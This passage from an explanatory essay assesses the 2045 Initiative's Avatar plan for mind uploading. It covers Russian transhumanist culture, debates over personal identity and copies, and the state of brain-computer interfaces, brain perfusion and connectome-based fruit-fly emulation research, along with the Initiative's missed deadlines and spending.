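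*Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein 2015) treats cryonics and the plan for robotic bodies as competing routes to immortality, and *The future of immortality* (Bernstein 2019) discusses KrioRus and the Avatar project in the same chapter. KrioRus preserves the body, or at least the brain, in liquid nitrogen for later repair, while the Avatar project aims to leave the body behind. Bernstein argues that the movement's quarrels about religion come from different assumptions about what a human being is, and that Russians have been revising those assumptions since before the revolution.

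She had expected KrioRus to resemble its American counterparts, where, according to an earlier study, customers tend to be libertarians who talk about insurance and investment. She found that Russians usually began by freezing relatives, and even pets. Some cryonicists told her that the state should provide the service to everyone, like medical insurance, and that they ran a company only because they had to. The Fedorovians went further. Svetlana Semenova, a leading scholar of Fedorov, refused to have her body frozen because she did not want to be resurrected with a chosen few. Itskov's offer to his investors contrasts sharply with this wish to include everyone.

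Bernstein also regards Itskov as an exception among Russian immortalists because he drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. Most of the others, including the atheists, want what she calls a Christian kind of immortality, in which one unique person exists for ever. Shchukin, the movement's early coordinator, drew on Eastern traditions too, and was more concerned with the survival of humanity as a whole. He and a colleague, Pavel Luksha, later promoted a "NeuroNet" in which minds could merge, but other transhumanists rejected it.

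This variety makes it harder to dismiss the whole movement as a religion presented in technical terms, a charge journalists often made in 2013. MIT Technology Review repeated the label "nerd religion" and called the avatar a fetish object containing "a copy of oneself" instead of a god or an ancestor. Bernstein told Kuchinov that scholars who describe transhumanism as an apocalyptic techno-religion are "somewhat mistaken". She said the Russian movements have religious themes but do not fit that description neatly. Public Books makes a related point in discussing the anthropologist Abou Farman's study of American transhumanists. In his account, they are secular materialists who have taken up questions that used to belong to religion, about what the universe is for and how to escape death.

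The charge of resembling a religion fits Itskov better than it fits KrioRus. He called for a spiritual revolution, and Vice reported that the Initiative wanted a new religion and a new ethics because most existing faiths offer immortality only after death. The resemblance may help explain why people find the plan attractive, but it has no bearing on whether a mind can run on an artificial brain.

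Bernstein's own, more practical criticism is that the transhumanists she met had hardly thought about the society they would live in for ever. They assumed there would always be electricity, servers to store their minds and people to top up the liquid nitrogen. This criticism is especially awkward for Itskov, whose argument begins with the prediction that civilisation may collapse by mid-century.

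### The same person or a copy

Avatar A and Avatar B raise no special problem about identity, since the person's own brain keeps working. The problem begins with Avatar C. Even if the operation went as Itskov imagined, nobody else could tell whether the patient had survived or had died and been replaced by a perfect copy, because the copy would remember the patient's life and sincerely report that the transfer had worked.

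Speakers in New York differed on what a transfer must preserve. Hayworth, the connectome researcher, said that "our identity is encoded in the structural connections among our brain's neurons", which suggests that a person survives wherever someone reproduces those connections accurately. Koene wanted to replicate a person's sense of being, which he thought mental processes produce. Natasha Vita-More, a designer and transhumanist, held that the body is also a necessary part of personal identity, so a new brain would need a suitable body. Minsky saw no theoretical objection to copying a mind onto another platform, which leaves open whether the copy would be the same person.

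Vice asked Koene what would happen if someone hacked a digital mind, and he could suggest only keeping a backup. Itskov replied that viruses and depression already "hack" people, and that a machine might be easier to repair. But if engineers can restore a mind from a backup, they can also start the backup while the original is still running, which would create two people with the same memories and separate experiences. They could not both be identical to the one person who existed before. Anyone who equates a person with a pattern of connections has to explain which of them, if either, is the original.

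If the process only produces a copy of the patient, some of Itskov's arguments still hold. A society of copies would need no food, and it would keep the knowledge and skills of the people it replaced. But copying would not protect the right not to die, because a patient who wants to go on living gains nothing from a successor who merely resembles them. Anyone who takes that right seriously has a reason to prefer the approach of Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who attended the New York congress and works on repairing the damage that causes ageing. His approach would leave the patient's brain in place, and he told Vice that a biological solution would be easier and would come first.

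Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that copying digital minds was a greater danger than immortality. He expected people to adapt to endless life fairly easily, with new social norms and some changes to religious teaching. But once minds are digital, their owners or other people could copy, edit or rewind them at will, or split them into several identities. Armstrong believed that nothing in modern societies, which rest on the idea of the separate individual, had prepared people for this.

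His Oxford colleague Sandberg raised the ethics of the research itself in a talk in New York called "Making Minds Morally". Sandberg argued that if people want a good future, their methods for reaching it "had better be good as well". For Avatar C, this applies above all to failed attempts, because early artificial brains would probably be faulty. If a finished one could hold a person, a faulty one might hold a person who was confused or in pain.

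## Whether the plan could work, and how its dates have fared

Randal Koene, the Initiative's science director, worked mainly on Avatar C, the transfer of a personality into an artificial brain. He called it an essential and technically very difficult part of the project. His case, which he set out in a talk at the New York congress and in the review he wrote afterwards, is much more specific than the manifesto.

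### Koene's case for whole brain emulation

Koene used "simulation" for a generic model and "emulation" for a reproduction of one particular case, such as a piece of one patient's brain. A simulated human brain might show how people in general form memories, but an emulation would have to contain the memories of the person it was made from.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the difference by how the model works, following a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out.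 An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Itskov's plan needs an emulation in both senses.

Koene listed four requirements. Researchers must test repeatedly to find out how much detail matters. If a model made only of neurons fails, for example, they might add glial cells, which support the neurons, and try again. They must also map the brain's structure to learn which parts can affect which others. Then they must measure how each part behaves by recording its input and output signals and fitting a mathematical function that converts the inputs into the outputs. Finally, they need hardware that can run all these functions together, which would be the artificial brain.

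This method is attractive because nobody would have to understand the mind as a whole before copying it. In New York, Minsky also distinguished copying a mind from fully understanding it. But the method only works if researchers can measure enough of the brain and the parts they leave out do not matter.

### Berger's memory prosthesis

Koene's best evidence was Theodore Berger's work on the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that people need to form new memories. Berger's device records the signals entering part of the hippocampus, calculates what healthy tissue would have sent on, and stimulates the next group of neurons in that pattern, all without a theory of what the memory is about. By June 2013 Berger had shown that the principle worked in rats, according to Sterling (2013), the editor of a biotechnology magazine, and Koene expected human trials within a few years.

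The trials did take place, and in 2018 Robert Hampson of Wake Forest School of Medicine, with Berger and other colleagues, reported results from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for diagnosis. The team recorded how each patient's neurons fired when they did well on a memory task, built a model from the recordings, and used it to stimulate the hippocampus during later tasks. Patients' memory scores rose by about 35%. A 2024 follow-up had more mixed results. Stimulation clearly changed performance in just over a fifth of the cases tested, and improvements outnumbered declines by about two to one.

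These results support Koene's third requirement, since a fitted function helped living tissue without anyone decoding the memories. But the device assisted a hippocampus that was still there, and it used only a small sample of the region's neurons. Nobody has replaced a person's hippocampus with a chip that does its work. Berger told MIT Technology Review in 2013, "If I needed to become a machine I would," and said that parts of his body were starting to break down.

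### Doubts among the speakers

Several of the scientists who spoke alongside Itskov had reservations about his plan. In Segal's New York Times article of June 2013, George Church called it "not a real road map". Church did not object to combining people with technology. "We already augment ourselves extensively," he told the congress, according to Dillow and Krasnove, and he advised the audience to get used to it. His criticism was fair, because the manifesto listed products and dates without saying which experiments had to succeed before the next stage could begin. Koene's four requirements are closer to a road map, but they cover only Avatar C.

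According to Sterling, Minsky did not expect people to become machines with replaceable parts by 2045, though he added, "But who knows."

Rothblatt was more hopeful, but her comparison with once-ridiculed organ transplants, in the same New York Times article, is weak evidence that the plan is feasible. Surgeons had successfully transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954, so the sceptics of the early 1960s doubted that an operation that had already worked could be extended, whereas no one has yet transferred even an animal's mind.

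Rothblatt also told the congress that biotechnologists were preparing to move minds from failing bodies into computers as "mindclones". According to *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, mindclones are now "available in unconscious formats". These are AI programs that imitate a person, so they resemble the diary model more than an emulation.

Stuart Hameroff has a more basic objection. He and Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a neuron's internal skeleton. If they are right, a computer that reproduced every signal between neurons would still lack the processes that consciousness depends on. Hameroff therefore proposed quantum teleportation, which nobody knows how to do with a brain. It transfers the exact quantum state of one object to another and destroys that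 state in the original.

Most neuroscientists reject the hypothesis, and Koene called it controversial. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warmth would destroy such quantum states in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly for them to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation.

Koene's method could also fail for a less exotic reason. A connectome records the synapses, the junctions between neurons, but neurons also affect one another outside them. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in 2012 that if these other interactions prove essential, an upload might have to include every atom of the brain. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* quotes him as saying that the computing power for that is "completely out of the question" unless one's descendants survive "for galactic timescales". Seung has since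 helped to lead the mapping of the fruit fly's brain, so he evidently thinks connectomes are worth having even if they are not enough for an upload.

### Avatar A: control and touch

Scientists had demonstrated the central component of Avatar A before the New York congress. In 2012 an American team reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke had used a brain implant to steer a robot arm, pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. At the congress, José Carmena of the University of California, Berkeley, said such systems were limited because they relied largely on the brain learning to use the device and carried too little information to control all the movements a sophisticated robot could make. His colleague Michel Maharbiz added that implants damage small blood vessels, can cause infections and gradually stop picking up useful signals.

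Researchers have since made progress on each of these problems. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed man who used one set of electrodes to control a robot arm and a second set to feel when its fingers touched something. With the sense of touch, his median time for moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10. In 2025 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, described a paralysed man who used a robot arm for seven months with little recalibration. At the end of that year the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that a man with a spinal injury was using an implant to steer a wheelchair and a robot dog.

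So parts of Avatar A exist in the laboratory. But an arm or a robot dog is much simpler to control than a humanoid body, and artificial touch covers only a few patches of the hand, whereas the manifesto promised all five senses by 2025. The users have been paralysed patients, mostly in clinical trials. According to the manifesto, Avatars would become as popular as cars, but healthy people have little reason to accept brain surgery when they can control a robot with a headset and gloves. The plan missed its 2020 deadline for a finished Avatar A.

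### Avatar B: keeping a brain alive

In New York, Kaplan, Berger and Mikhail Lebedev of Duke University held a round table on using blood substitutes to keep a brain alive in an artificial body. The best later evidence comes from pigs. In 2019 scientists at Yale pumped an artificial fluid through pig brains, starting four hours after the animals died, and restored some of the cells' activity for six hours. They deliberately prevented the neurons from firing together, so the brains showed no sign of consciousness. In 2023 a team at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center kept an anaesthetised pig's brain working for about five hours with a pump that controlled its blood supply separately from the rest of the body.

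Kaplan suggested that a well-supported brain might last 200 to 300 years. The experiments have lasted hours, and the pig brain that kept working was still inside the animal's head. Avatar B would also need a brain-computer interface that carries everything the nerves normally carry, including sight and hearing. The plan's date for this stage was 2025, but nothing close to Avatar B exists.

Head transplants, which get more publicity, have a different obstacle. A transplanted head has to control a human body through a severed spinal cord, and Robert White's monkeys could move their eyes and mouths but never their new bodies. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero and colleagues in Moscow reported in 2026 that they had cut the spinal cords of three pigs and treated them with a surgical sealant, and that all three could later stand and walk unsteadily. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*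 quotes the advice of Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation, to "pay zero attention" to Canavero's claims. Even if the result holds up, it does little for Avatar B, because a robot has no spinal cord to join.

### Avatar C: flies, mice and people

In 2013 Koene made one forecast that can now be tested. He thought a project to analyse and emulate a fruit fly's brain could feasibly start by 2018 if tools for measuring brain function improved as fast as those for mapping its structure.

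He was right about brain structure. Scientists published electron microscope images of a whole adult fly brain in 2018, and others used them to complete its connectome in 2024. Recording neurons' activity has progressed more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no method could individually record more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists modelling the fly brain therefore have to guess much of what each neuron does from its connections.

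In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, claimed that this was enough. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a model that used only the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. A video showed the fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating in a virtual world.

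Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model had about 140,000 neurons, but it controlled the body through a handful of them, and software trained to imitate real flies produced the leg movements. The company compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. The visual system was running but had little influence on behaviour. Hunger, learning and hormones were largely missing.

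The Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene co-founded to promote brain emulation, rejected the word "upload" even though it had good reason to welcome a success. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* mainly argues that a body already programmed to walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to check that the neurons inside it fire as they do in a living fly.

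Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington illustrated the problem by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. After training, the worm model made the fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

In November 2026, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reported a stricter test. Muñoz Arias ran two complete maps of the fly's brain and nerve cord, one female and one male, each with about 160,000 neurons. He recorded all the engineered help the fly received and shuffled the connections to see which results depended on the real wiring. Some behaviour came from the wiring alone, such as extending the proboscis when sugar touched the mouthparts and resisting when the legs were pushed. But the fly could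 not stand up or coordinate its six legs, and in free flight it tipped over within about a quarter of a second. It needed engineered controllers to walk or fly, although the connectome could steer them.

Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had appeared to find food by smell. His version reached about 23 of 32 food sources. When he switched off a rule the programmers had written by hand, it reached about two, no better than wandering at random. The network contributed a single number to the rule, and when he fixed that number, a network with shuffled connections did just as well.

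His two flies also behaved differently. The male, for instance, backed away from a touch on the antenna, but the female did not. Some of the differences came from gaps in the data. With only one animal of each sex, he could not tell whether the rest reflected sex, individual character or errors in the maps. This matters for Itskov's goal because transferring a personality requires preserving the differences between individuals.

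The worm is also a reason for doubt, because scientists have had a map of its nervous system since 1986 and still cannot emulate it. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

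Larger brains are much further from being fully mapped. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and contains about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years. It would then be finished around 2035, when Itskov planned the first transfer of a human personality, or several years later. Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Without a complete map, Eon would have to infer most of the connections.

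Cost is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of mapping one neuron at about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, nearly twice the combined fortune of all the billionaires Itskov wrote to in 2012. The price should keep falling because AI now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand, which could also make the estimate for the mouse too cautious. Hardware is a smaller problem. A simplified mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, and supercomputers have already run crude networks on nearly the scale of a human brain.

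Measuring function in a living human brain is harder to speed up, because light and electrodes can reach only so many neurons without damaging the tissue. Mapping structure requires a dead brain, chemically fixed and cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. This method has worked for flies, but a human patient would have to die first, and so could not go under anaesthetic and wake up in a new body the way Itskov imagined.

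The target date for Avatar C has not yet passed. But by Koene's standard, no one has built a working emulation of any animal's brain, and the plan allows only nine more years to emulate a person's.

### Avatar D: a body of light or nanorobots

Avatar D is not due until the 2040s, and its two versions are not equally plausible as engineering. A hologram is a pattern of light that looks solid but cannot store memories or lift a cup. A computer elsewhere would have to run the mind, and the hologram would only be a picture of its owner. The Initiative published no physical design that solves this problem.

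The nanorobot version has a proposal behind it, the "utility fog" that the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall described in 1993, in which microscopic robots would link arms to form any object. Church's talk in New York covered nanorobots built partly from DNA, with their own sensors and simple logic. The nearest working demonstration is much cruder. In 2014 engineers at Harvard had 1,024 robots, each about three centimetres wide, move across a table to form flat shapes such as a star, which took about 12 hours.

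### What the Initiative paid for

The only research project the Initiative is known to have funded is REBRAIN 2045, an attempt led by Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky (also spelled Witali Dunin-Barkowski) to work out the brain's design. Koene described it as theoretical work with early funding from the Initiative, and Dunin-Barkovsky reported on it in New York. How much money he received is unclear. He forecast a full-scale working model of the brain by 2021, but this did not happen, and none of the fly models described above builds on his project.

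American public money paid for much of the progress since 2013. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which describes another fly simulation, credits the US government's BRAIN Initiative in its acknowledgements with supporting FlyWire, the project behind the fly connectome. Church and Boyden had attended the initiative's launch. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the human trials of Berger's memory prosthesis.

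The Initiative could still have helped indirectly, by bringing scientists together or attracting newcomers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so even a few recruits would have made a difference. They thank Boyden, Hayworth and Sandberg, who all spoke at the New York congress, for their advice. But all three were already working on the brain or on emulation before they spoke there, and there is no record of a laboratory or a discovery that began at either congress.

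In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wondered how much of the Initiative's activity was research and how much was publicity. About $3 million is known to have been spent on promotion, and no figure for research has been disclosed, which suggests that the activity was mostly publicity.
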